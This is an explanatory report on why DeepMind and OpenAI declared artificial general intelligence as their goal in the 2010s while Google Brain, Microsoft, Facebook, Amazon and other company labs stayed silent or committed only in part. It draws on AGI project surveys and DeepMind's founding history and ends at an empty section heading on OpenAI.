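# Why some large AI labs committed to general intelligence early and others were slow

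## Company AI labs and the idea of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, usually at about human level or above. In the 2010s two young organisations, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, publicly said they meant to build it. Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, Microsoft Research, IBM, Apple, Amazon and the Chinese internet firms hired the same kind of researchers, often with more money, but for most of the decade they either did not name AGI as a goal or limited that goal to a single project.

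A company's stated commitment to AGI, meaning a public declaration that building it is the goal, can differ a good deal from its working commitment, meaning the staff, computing power and money it directs at that goal. What it releases is a separate matter, since a lab with modest public aims can publish a method that a more ambitious lab then uses. "Slow" describes only when a lab committed itself. Many able people thought an early commitment was a mistake, and they may have had good reasons.

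### The original aim and the turn to single tasks

AI began with general intelligence as its aim. In August 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to help pay for a two-month, ten-man study at Dartmouth College the following summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They granted that computers might be too small and slow for some of this, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines. By 2020 some labs had come to believe nearly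 the opposite, that the bigger obstacle was a lack of computing power.

Two of the four people who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence worked for companies. Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon was a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly. Their involvement suggests that large companies are not inherently uninterested in general intelligence.

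In the Dartmouth proposal, John McCarthy, the Dartmouth mathematician who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and three co-signatories hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more of their problems in a summer. This is milder than the account in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), which says McCarthy expected success within a few months. Still, the period was optimistic. In a 1958 speech quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that within a "visible future" the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

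What Simon predicted did not happen anywhere near on schedule, and by the end of the 1960s, according to Roitblat, most researchers had settled for solving particular problems. Chess shows how this narrowing worked. Successful chess programs treated the game as a tree of moves, replies and replies to those replies, and searched it for a good branch. This was much simpler than general intelligence, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter had argued as late as 1979 would be needed to win. Search suits chess because chess is what Simon called a well-structured problem, in which the legal moves are fixed, the position is always fully known, and anyone can check whether a line of play ends in a win. Few problems outside games come in that form, so someone has to put the others into it before a program can search for a solution.

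Narrow AI is built for one task or a small set of tasks, such as speech recognition or chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* includes medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving among its examples. Perhaps the best-known example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. Voss and Jovanović object that most of the intelligence in such systems belongs to the programmer, who works out how to solve the problem and leaves the machine to carry out the solution. Peter Voss has a stake in this argument because he runs a company that sells a rival approach, but the description fits Deep Blue well.

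The field also went through AI winters, periods when it lost funding and standing because its promises had not been met. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) describes two such periods. British and American government funding began to fall in the late 1960s, at least partly because ambitious projects had failed to deliver. Companies then led a revival in the 1980s, when nearly every major American corporation had an AI group. The revival was based on expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying hand-written rules to a store of facts. Faith in these systems faded by the end of the decade, and by the 1990s AI had such a poor reputation in business that people selling its methods had to stop calling them AI. Many of the researchers who later ran company labs had lived through some of this, and it affected what they were willing to say in public.

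### Where the term AGI came from

Once "AI" had come to mean chess programs and speech recognisers, people who still wanted to build general intelligence needed another term. The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 draft paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. He feared that self-copying factories, or production run entirely by machines, would let a country build an arsenal so fast that its rivals would feel pressed to strike first. He defined advanced AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and do practically any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, because he was concerned with whether they could replace people.

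The phrase spread by another route. In about 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build machines with broad abilities at human level and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel told the same story in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He said there that he thought the phrase lacked pizazz. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after the book was named.

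Voss, who wrote part of the book, instead remembers coining the term together with Goertzel and Legg. Goertzel's version is probably closer to the truth, if only because he gives the credit to someone else. Either way, all three wanted to return to the aim of the 1950s and needed a name that set it apart from what nearly everyone else in AI was doing.

Goertzel had two reasons for avoiding the older label, "strong AI". Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed to him a needless insult to the people who had built Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He acknowledged that the new name also had faults, writing that no real system will ever be completely general and that nobody has a very clear idea of what intelligence is.

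Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", was one of the three founders of DeepMind in 2010. DeepMind was the first company lab to take general intelligence as its purpose.

### What people mean by it

There has never been a settled definition of AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several, which measure different things. Gubrud's is based on replacing people in factories and armies. Goertzel's, from 2014, concerns how well a system generalises across goals and contexts, and doesn't mention human level. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The list also cites press reports from December 2024 of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *The Myth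 of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) regard the notion as vague and mostly useful to the people raising money on it, and they point out that Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

Much of the confusion comes from conflating how many kinds of thing a system can do with how well it does them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but could barely string a paragraph together. "Superintelligence" refers to how well a system does things. Tewari (2026), in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*, takes it to mean a hypothetical level of intelligence far beyond human capabilities, which is how the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in his 2014 book.

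People have continued to use the term "AGI" loosely since the 2010s. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the company's new model that he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. Because the term is so loose, a research director's silence about AGI in the 2010s is hard to interpret. The director might have doubted that anyone could build it, or might have been funding work towards it while finding the word embarrassing.

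### The methods the labs worked on

Most of the work in these labs was machine learning, in which a program improves with experience instead of following rules written out in full. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is made of simple, connected calculating units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the output is right more often. Deep learning was decades old by 2012, when a deep network won ImageNet, an annual contest in labelling photographs. Most of the field switched to deep learning within a few years.

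In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, shifting towards the actions that earned rewards. Turck (2018), in *Frontier AI*, describes it as an interesting old idea that few people could get to work until DeepMind used it in 2013 to teach a program to play Atari video games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules.

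AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue, since it mastered three games with one method. But it had to be trained separately for each game, and all three are well-structured problems in Simon's sense. Turck reports other researchers' complaint that such a program has no idea it is playing a game. The result could therefore encourage someone who already believed in the goal of general intelligence without persuading a sceptic.

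A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people can use it for many tasks. These models arrived late in the 2010s. For most of that decade, researchers who spoke of a path to general intelligence were more likely to be thinking of game-playing agents or theories borrowed from neuroscience than of language models.

### What an industrial research lab is

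An industrial research lab is a research group that a company funds and gives some freedom to work on things other than its products. Bell Labs is the usual model. Its scientists invented the transistor, and one of them, Claude Shannon, developed the mathematical theory of information, which had no immediate use in the company's telephone business.

People in a company's research lab can spend years on a question that may come to nothing. They publish papers and care what scientists at other institutions think of them. A product team in the same company has customers and a release date, and its managers judge it by whether the product works and sells. The company can still cut the lab's budget, move its researchers onto a product or ask them to justify the last five years of work, and labs differ a great deal in how often that happens.

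A university group has more formal independence than a company lab but much less money. Professors apply for grants, teach, and rely on students who leave after a few years. The funding gap was visible even at Dartmouth, where the organisers asked the foundation for salaries of $1,200 for academic participants and assumed that IBM and Bell Labs would keep paying their own employees. By the late 2010s the gap was very large. Turck, an investor who toured the field in early 2018, found that company labs routinely paid millions for top researchers and that universities struggled to keep the people they had trained. The gap in computing power had also grown. The University of Toronto team that won ImageNet in 2012 trained its network on two graphics chips in five or six days. In 2017 Facebook announced that it could train a network on ImageNet in one hour, using 256 graphics chips.

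Companies and universities were not sharply divided. Work, who interviewed a dozen machine learning researchers in 2016, warns that neither group is uniform, and people moved between them or held posts in both. Yann LeCun, for example, ran Facebook's lab while remaining a professor at New York University.

These are the labs that matter most for the decade, in order of founding.

| Lab | Parent company | Founded | First leaders |
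|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Research | IBM | 1945 | Wallace Eckert |
| Microsoft Research | Microsoft | 1991 | Rick Rashid |
| DeepMind | None at first; Google from 2014 | 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Google Brain | Google | 2011 | Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado, Andrew Ng |
| Institute of Deep Learning | Baidu | 2013 | Robin Li, Kai Yu |
| Facebook AI Research (FAIR) | Facebook | 2013 | Yann LeCun |
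| OpenAI | None; founded as a nonprofit | 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever |
| Microsoft Research AI | Microsoft (a unit of Microsoft Research) | 2017 | Eric Horvitz |

IBM Research and Microsoft Research are much older than the other labs and covered all of computing, with AI as one subject among many. Microsoft opened its lab in 1991, as AI's reputation in business was declining.

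Google's two labs are the most useful for working out causes. From 2014 Google owned both Google Brain and DeepMind, for which it had paid between $400 million and $600 million, according to press estimates that Work cites. Both labs could draw on Google's wealth, but only DeepMind was founded to pursue general intelligence, so that wealth cannot explain the difference between them. In 2018 Turck described DeepMind as a group of 700 people working largely on fundamental research, and Google Brain as the more applied of the two. He also thought that many of the company labs were pursuing AGI "explicitly or implicitly". An implicit pursuit is harder to identify because there is no declaration to quote, so the evidence has to come from budgets, hiring and the choice of projects.

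### Why 2010 to 2020

The decade runs from the founding of DeepMind in 2010 to the launch of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in 2020. When DeepMind was founded, few researchers worked on deep learning, and a company that announced AGI as its goal had very little evidence to support it. *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) calls GPT-3's launch a landmark because the model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and could handle a wide range of language tasks without extensive retraining for each. After that, every lab had the same striking evidence, and soon a commercial reason to act on it. A company that took up general intelligence in 2023 may have been following the market, but one that did so in 2010 or 2015 must have had some other reason.

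## What each company said it was building, 2010 to 2020

DeepMind and OpenAI each described themselves as an organisation for building general intelligence. The other companies' aims are harder to establish. One mentioned AGI after its program won at a video game, another employed a chief scientist who hoped to build it, and several never mentioned it. The record of how far the companies differed is incomplete, which makes it harder to explain why they differed.

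Companies' statements about AGI did not always match their spending or products. Amazon had no stated commitment to AGI, but it donated computing resources to OpenAI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) noted the donation and found no AGI work at Amazon itself. Kimera, a small company in Oregon, unveiled a product called Nigel in 2016 and claimed that it was the first AGI technology ready for commercial use. Nigel was a personal assistant program, roughly like Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa.

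Public statements are the easiest evidence to check because they leave a dated record. Budgets are much harder, since outsiders usually have to guess from staff numbers how much of a lab's effort goes towards general intelligence. Released code and products are public, but outsiders can't tell from them what their makers hoped they would lead to, since one researcher might see a network as a step towards AGI while a colleague sees it as a better translation service.

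### Degrees of stated commitment

A plain yes or no would hide most of what is interesting about the companies' statements. Five positions cover the range, from the strongest commitment to its opposite:

- Goal of the whole organisation: the lab says that it exists to build general intelligence.
- Goal of one project: a named group inside a larger company aims at general intelligence, and the rest of the company does not.
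- Loose aspiration: an executive, a researcher or a press statement mentions general intelligence as a hope, with no named group working towards it.
- Silence: the company talks about AI, often a great deal, without adopting general intelligence as an aim.
- Open rejection: the company argues in public that the goal is mistaken or makes no sense.

This scale suits individual labs better than whole companies. Google owned both DeepMind, which ranked at the top, and Google Brain, which said nothing on the subject, so asking what "Google" thought is not very meaningful. Facebook's lab is hard to place even on its own, because one of its projects aimed at general-purpose agents while its director, Yann LeCun, doubted that any intelligence is truly general.

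### How the surveys worked

The closest thing to a systematic record is *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank that studies threats to civilisation as a whole, wanted to know who might build AGI and how carefully they would do it. Earlier surveys had compared the technical designs of selected projects, but Baum tried to list every active project in the world.

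He searched widely, though mostly in places where people already used the term. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, his sources included 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar and drew on what he already knew. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European academic effort to simulate the brain.

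McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey between June and September 2020, as GPT-3 was appearing. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up on suggestions from readers of the earlier survey.

They included a project if it described itself as AGI, or if it did research and development on something that people consider to be AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. The project also had to be active, meaning that it had a visible update between 2018 and 2020. A research paper, a blog post or a change to a website was enough, even if it showed no progress, because a project might be doing its real work in private.

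Fitzgerald and colleagues left out any project that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless building AGI was an explicitly stated goal. They did this because there was far too much deep learning research to survey project by project, and including all of it would have produced only the unremarkable finding that many people were doing deep learning.

This rule is the most important one for the large companies, because most of their AI labs worked mainly on deep learning, and such a lab got onto the list by declaring general intelligence as its goal. The list is therefore decent evidence of what labs said they were pursuing, but rather poor evidence of what they were actually working towards. Using it to show that only the declared labs were working towards general intelligence would be circular.

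Once Fitzgerald and colleagues had included a project, they read its public material and classified the project by type of institution, whether it published its code, military connections, country, stated goals, attention to safety, and size. For goals, they counted only explicit statements by the project or its team, gave most weight to those by its leaders, and ignored statements by a parent company. On that basis, only three projects had profit as a goal, although 45 projects belonged to for-profit corporations. The researchers warn that the real number with that goal is probably higher.

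They used five size bands, from "small" (about five full-time staff or fewer) to "large" (about 50 or more). They also considered funding, publications and outside collaborators, so the bands are approximate. Where a lab mixed AGI with other research, they tried to judge only the AGI part.

### Seventy-two projects, few of them in large companies

The 2020 survey lists 72 active projects with a presence in 37 countries. Nearly all of the increase from Baum's 45 came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues recounted the projects active in 2017, using what they now knew. They added 24 that Baum had missed and that were still active in 2020, and one that had since stopped, which brought the 2017 figure to 70. By 2020, 13 of those 70 had dropped out and 15 new projects had started.

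Of the 39 projects that appear only in the later survey, 25 were small, 12 were small to medium and two were medium. The survey found 26 of the 39 through Crunchbase, GitHub and readers' suggestions.

Large companies played little part in this movement. Only six of the 72 projects belonged to publicly traded companies, and Baum had already listed all six in 2017. The only public-company project that disappeared was Maluuba, a Montréal language-research firm that Microsoft bought and absorbed into its own research organisation. The researchers found no other large company that declared an AGI project between the two surveys, even though companies were spending heavily on deep learning at the time. This is probably the best evidence that large companies were slow in any precise sense.

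The surveys are less useful for the first half of the decade, because the retrospective count for 2017 goes back only to activity in 2015 and nobody made a comparable list for 2010 or 2012. For those years we have to rely on the founding dates and early statements of particular labs.

### Where each company stood

The table below covers the six projects at publicly traded companies and OpenAI, which by 2020 was a nonprofit with a profit-making arm. The statements, sizes and entries on code come from the 2020 survey. The survey does not rate commitment, so the placements are this report's judgement, based on the statements.

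| Lab | What it said about general intelligence | Stated commitment | Size of AGI effort | Published AGI code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (Google) | Works "from the premise that AI needs to be general" | Whole organisation | Large | Yes |
| OpenAI | Seeks "the path to safe artificial general intelligence" | Whole organisation | Large | Yes |
| Microsoft Research AI | Wants "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence" | One project | Medium to large | No |
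| CommAI (Facebook) | Aims to develop "general-purpose artificial agents" | One project | Medium | Yes |
| Baidu Research | Claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI | Loose aspiration | Small to medium | No |
| Tencent AI Lab | Reported in 2019 that a game-playing agent would bring it closer to AGI | Loose aspiration | Small to medium | No |
| Uber AI Labs | No statement by Uber quoted | Silence | Medium | No |

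Uber started its lab in 2016 by buying Geometric Intelligence, a start-up built on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's ideas about how AGI might learn from less data than deep learning needs. Uber is an exception because Fitzgerald and colleagues counted its lab on the basis of this origin and quote nothing from the company itself about wanting AGI. The purchase could support a label of "loose aspiration", but Uber could have bought the start-up without adopting Marcus's ambitions.

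Excluding Uber, the labs that made stronger statements also had larger efforts, which suggests that the statements were more than publicity. But the two columns are not fully independent. To estimate the size of a mixed lab's AGI effort, the researchers had to decide which of its work counted as AGI, and the lab's own description must have influenced that decision. Microsoft Research AI, for example, had more than 100 researchers, but much of their work was not specifically about AGI, so it falls in a lower band than its total staff would suggest.

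A lab's attention to safety also hints at how seriously it took the goal, because a lab that expects to build general intelligence has a reason to study how it might go wrong. DeepMind and OpenAI both had people working on safety and collaborated on it. Facebook had joined an industry partnership that expressed concern about AI safety, but the researchers found no direct safety work by CommAI. They found no engagement with the safety of AGI by Microsoft Research AI, Baidu, Tencent or Uber.

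The only labs in the table that made AGI the goal of the whole organisation were those founded to pursue it. No established company in the table reorganised itself around that goal during the decade. Some smaller companies also had AGI as their goal from the start. Vicarious, a San Francisco firm founded in 2010, said that it would automate more and more general tasks until it reached AGI. GoodAI, a Prague company run by a computer game entrepreneur, wanted to develop general AI "as fast as possible".

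The 2020 survey mentions other large companies only in an appendix of projects that the researchers considered but left out, with a reason for each.

| Lab or company | Reason for leaving it out | Stated commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | "Not sufficiently focused on AGI" | Silence |
| Amazon | "No indications of AGI projects were found" | Silence |
| Apple | "No indications of AGI projects were found" | Silence |
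| Alibaba | "No indications of AGI projects were found" | Silence |
| Twitter | "No indications of AGI projects were found" | Silence |
| Intel | "Not explicitly AGI" | Silence |
| IBM's cognitive computing project | Developed hardware related to AGI, "not AGI itself" | Loose aspiration |
| Salesforce | "No AGI R&D found" | Loose aspiration |

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched with particular care for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter. They found none that were publicly identifiable, and thought this notable given how rich the companies were. Alibaba had five AI labs, all doing narrow AI, which worked on cities, speech, vision, language and decisions.

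Intel mentioned general AI in a 2017 policy paper, writing that there was "still a long way to go" before it became real, but the paper did not adopt it as an aim. Intel also made an experimental chip, Loihi, whose circuits imitate the way nerve cells signal to one another, and IBM had made a brain-inspired chip called TrueNorth. IBM's researchers hoped that this kind of work would let machines perform "more general tasks". This report therefore counts the project as a loose aspiration, though making a chip that might one day run a general intelligence is different from trying to build one.

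None of the companies in either table openly rejected general intelligence as a goal. Those that were not pursuing it talked about other things. Individual scientists, including some at these companies, did argue against it in public.

### Salesforce and the importance of a label

In 2016 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, bought MetaMind, a start-up that analysed images and text for businesses. MetaMind's founder, Richard Socher, became Salesforce's chief scientist, and MetaMind's technology went into Einstein, Salesforce's AI product. Socher himself reportedly aspired to build AGI, and he had expressed an interest in it on Twitter.

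Fitzgerald and colleagues considered Salesforce's Einstein because of the chief scientist's ambition. The project was clearly active, but they excluded it because it was not working towards AGI. Einstein applied AI to customer service, and nobody at Salesforce described it as anything grander. The chief scientist's personal hopes were not enough to qualify it, although the researchers did give weight to leaders' statements when coding the goals of projects they had already included.

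This seems right as a description of Einstein, but it less clearly describes everything Socher's team did. In an interview with HackerNoon, Socher said he was especially proud of the Natural Language Decathlon, a benchmark for language models that can perform ten complex tasks at once. Most language systems of the time did one task each, so this was research on a modest kind of generality.

The work that helped Baidu, by comparison, was a program that its researchers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated world, which Quartz described in *Baidu's AI learned English by learning to find apples in a maze*. The program learned to follow English instructions that were new to it, either because they combined familiar words in a new way or because they used words it had learned only in another kind of task. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention this result in their entry on Baidu and add that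 some observers considered it a significant breakthrough.

The list includes Baidu but not Salesforce because Baidu had claimed to be working on AGI and Salesforce had not. From their research alone, it is hard to see why they should be treated differently. Going by companies' claims is correct for a record of stated commitment, but it means that one company could be listed and another left out even if their research was similarly ambitious.

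Socher's interest seems to have been sincere. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Richard Socher*, he is now chief executive of Recursive Superintelligence, which he co-founded to build self-improving AI that will automate scientific discovery. In the 2010s, though, the aspiration was his rather than his employer's.

### What the surveys could miss or overcount

Both surveys relied on openly published information, and the 2020 researchers searched mainly in English, which matters most for the Chinese companies. Tencent's website did not mention AGI as a research interest. The company was listed because of a report that its program Juewu had beaten top players of a popular Chinese video game and would advance Tencent towards AGI. If the researchers had not found that report, Tencent would presumably have looked just like Alibaba. They translated some Chinese pages with Google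 Translate, but Alibaba's silence about AGI is still weaker evidence than Amazon's.

Apple is uncertain for another reason. Fitzgerald and colleagues say it might have been working on AGI without showing any sign of it, given its reputation for secrecy and its minimal website. They also estimate that perhaps six projects were hidden in 2020, because six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence until later. But the six from 2017 were start-ups that had not yet put up a website, so the estimate doesn't show what a very large company might conceal.

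In other respects the method overcounted. The three-year window kept Uber's lab on the list even though Uber had shut it down in 2020, while cutting 3,000 jobs during the pandemic. It also counted Baidu as active in 2020 because of a claim from 2018, although AGI no longer appeared to be a significant theme of its research by then. Both entries follow the rules, but a reader who takes "active in 2020" literally would overestimate how many large companies were still interested in AGI.

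The total of 72 needs even more caution because it counts every project equally. Some of the smallest look like one person's hobby, and the largest had over 100 times as many staff. One entry, which counts as much as DeepMind, is a GitHub project whose creator hoped eventually to produce a race of conscious beings and to copy human minds into machines.

The researchers recorded another 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it, and excluded them from the main count. They suspected that some were using the term to attract attention, for instance from people searching for it online. If so, "AGI" had become useful marketing for very small companies by 2020, while most of the largest companies still avoided the term.

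The errors that matter most for Google Brain are omissions. Fitzgerald and colleagues left it out because it was "mainly focused on machine learning", although they knew its researchers had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI research. That reason seems strange, since DeepMind's main method was also machine learning. The difference was that DeepMind had declared AGI as its goal and Google Brain had not. The exclusion is therefore evidence of what Google Brain said, but not of what its researchers thought they were doing.

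### A contemporary's view

In July 2017, four months before Baum finished his survey, Jack Clark sorted many of the same companies much less formally. Clark worked at OpenAI and wrote *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter about AI research. When Microsoft announced Microsoft Research AI that month, he used the newsletter to summarize who was building what.

Clark and the surveys agree about the companies at both ends of the scale. Clark named DeepMind, Vicarious, OpenAI and Nnaisense, a Swiss start-up, as organisations set up to pursue general intelligence, and the 2020 survey includes all of them. The survey found that Amazon and Apple had no AGI projects. Clark wrote that they had "made big bets on applied AI", so both companies were spending heavily on AI but had chosen to spend on applications.

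Clark was vaguer about Facebook, placing its lab somewhere between an advanced research and development facility and an AGI lab. This is compatible with the survey, which lists CommAI rather than the whole lab, but Clark's description reflects this mixture better than a single entry can.

Three accounts from the same week in 2017 described Microsoft's new AI unit of about 100 people differently. Clark called it "a dedicated AGI-development shop" that would compete with OpenAI and DeepMind. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017) described its goal more mildly, as "more general-purpose learning systems". Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions*, thought it roughly analogous to DeepMind but described its job as combining different AI technologies to make software smarter. Clark, whose wording was the strongest, worked at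 an AGI lab and may have been quicker than most to see the unit as another one. Microsoft's own words barely support the label "goal of one project".

Clark did not mention Google Brain among the AGI labs. The same issue of his newsletter covered the lab's work with a room of robot arms, which were learning to pick particular objects out of crowded bins and succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, but he treated this as robotics. That same month, a news report on the Microsoft announcement, carried by TechCentral, listed Google Brain alongside DeepMind, OpenAI and GoodAI as a rival in the race for more general learning systems. Google Brain had not declared whether it was in that race, so well-informed people could disagree about it.

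## How DeepMind and OpenAI were founded on the goal

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI believed in the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before they started the labs. By starting new organisations, they avoided the hardest step for anyone at an established company, which was to persuade a research director, and then the director's bosses, that AGI was sensible to fund. They wrote the goal into their plans, looked for backers who thought AGI was possible, and hired people who wanted to work on it. Protecting the goal once someone else was funding the work was much harder, and both labs struggled with it.

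### DeepMind's founders and first backers

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at University College London, in a research unit that used mathematical models to study the brain. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before earning a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. DeepMind's third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother and had worked on a telephone counselling service and on conflict resolution.

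In 2010 few investors would fund a company that had no product and expected to need decades. Hassabis and Legg looked for an investor at that summer's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the far future of technology run by the nonprofit now called MIRI. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, helped fund the event. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about chess, which Thiel had played seriously. Hassabis discussed how the bishop and knight keep the game interesting because they are worth about the same but move so differently. Thiel invited the founders back to pitch DeepMind, and his venture firm invested about £1.4 million.

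Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, also invested. Neither did so mainly for profit. Tallinn funded groups that study whether advanced AI could end in disaster, and he wanted people with those worries to have some contact with the people building it. Musk said in 2014 that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on them.

Two of DeepMind's three best-known early backers were afraid of what it might build. They agreed with the founders only that someone could build general intelligence, which few rich people believed in 2010. That was enough for them to invest, whereas a conventional investor would have asked when to expect a product.

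DeepMind's founders said their aim was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. This aim didn't commit the company to any particular product, and it gave a reason to work on things that had no market. Nobody was going to pay for a program that played old Atari games, but it was progress for people who wanted one learning method for many tasks.

### The sale to Google

DeepMind's research would need far more money than its first investors had supplied, and by late 2013 both Facebook and Google were interested in buying it. Musk may have contributed to this interest. According to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Musk had boasted about the company to Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then chief executive. Musk later made a bid for DeepMind himself.

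Google won the competition to buy DeepMind. In January 2014 The Information's *News Bulletin* reported that Google was paying more than $500 million, about the middle of the range in other press estimates, and had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. DeepMind's founders also got Google to agree not to use their work for military purposes, and the lab stayed in London.

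DeepMind's founders demanded an ethics board as a condition of selling the company. This was an odd demand for a company best known for software that played *Breakout*, and it made sense only if they expected to build something much more dangerous. If they had seen AGI as a marketing line, they would have had little reason to use bargaining power on an ethics board, so the sale terms are better evidence than their slogan that they meant what they said.

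### Why Google would pay for it

Google already had Google Brain, which had not made AGI its goal, and it could have kept hiring deep learning researchers one at a time instead of buying DeepMind. It bought DeepMind partly because Page had long been interested in AI. In 2000 he told an interviewer that artificial intelligence would be "the ultimate version of Google", because a perfect search engine would have to understand both the question and everything on the web. In 2007 he told a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale, and that it was closer than people thought.

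None of this made AGI the company's stated goal, and Page's remarks were a loose aspiration on the scale used above. But he and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, held most of the voting power at Google, so Page could act on an aspiration that IBM's chief executive would have had to defend to investors.

Page also seems to have been much less afraid of AI than Musk. According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that Page had once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly prefers his own species to other kinds of mind. In his testimony, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to that insult. He was suing OpenAI at the time and had an interest in a founding story that made him the defender of humanity. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who had heard the two men argue, had already described the quarrel in a 2017 book, so Musk did not invent it for the trial.

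I would not take the purchase alone as proof that Google had adopted DeepMind's goal, because ordinary business reasons could explain it. Google got a strong team in a field where good people were scarce, and it kept that team away from Facebook. The price was under 5 per cent of Google's profit for 2013. An executive with no interest in AGI could have defended the deal on those grounds. Facebook's interest also suggests that a company could want DeepMind without sharing its goal. Mark Zuckerberg wanted DeepMind too, and he was about to put LeCun, a sceptic about general intelligence, in charge of Facebook's own lab.

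Page's views matter more for what came afterwards, because Google went on paying.

### DeepMind under Google

DeepMind's British accounts show losses of about £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019, the year its parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off a debt of £1.1 billion. In 2020 DeepMind reported a profit of about £44 million. These figures are a poor measure of what the research was worth, because nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, at prices the group set itself. They do show that Alphabet was willing to spend hundreds of millions of pounds a year on the lab.

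Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind had cost around $250 million to run in 2016, not counting computing, and might now cost half a billion a year. DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, had made a profit of about $20 billion in 2016, so he thought DeepMind was "fairly cheap" even if it brought in no money.

DeepMind found it easier to get money than independence. The ethics board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Musk was a member, and within months he helped start a rival lab. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

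According to the book review's summary of Mallaby's history, Google's founders sympathised with the long-term aim, while Sundar Pichai had a nearer-term focus. Pichai took over from Page as head of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019. If this account is right, DeepMind depended on Page's good opinion for its protection, and a contract could not preserve that after he left.

The promise about military use has not held either. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026) discusses the account of Alex Turner, who resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the American defence department use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The essay points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen.

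### OpenAI and the fear of Google

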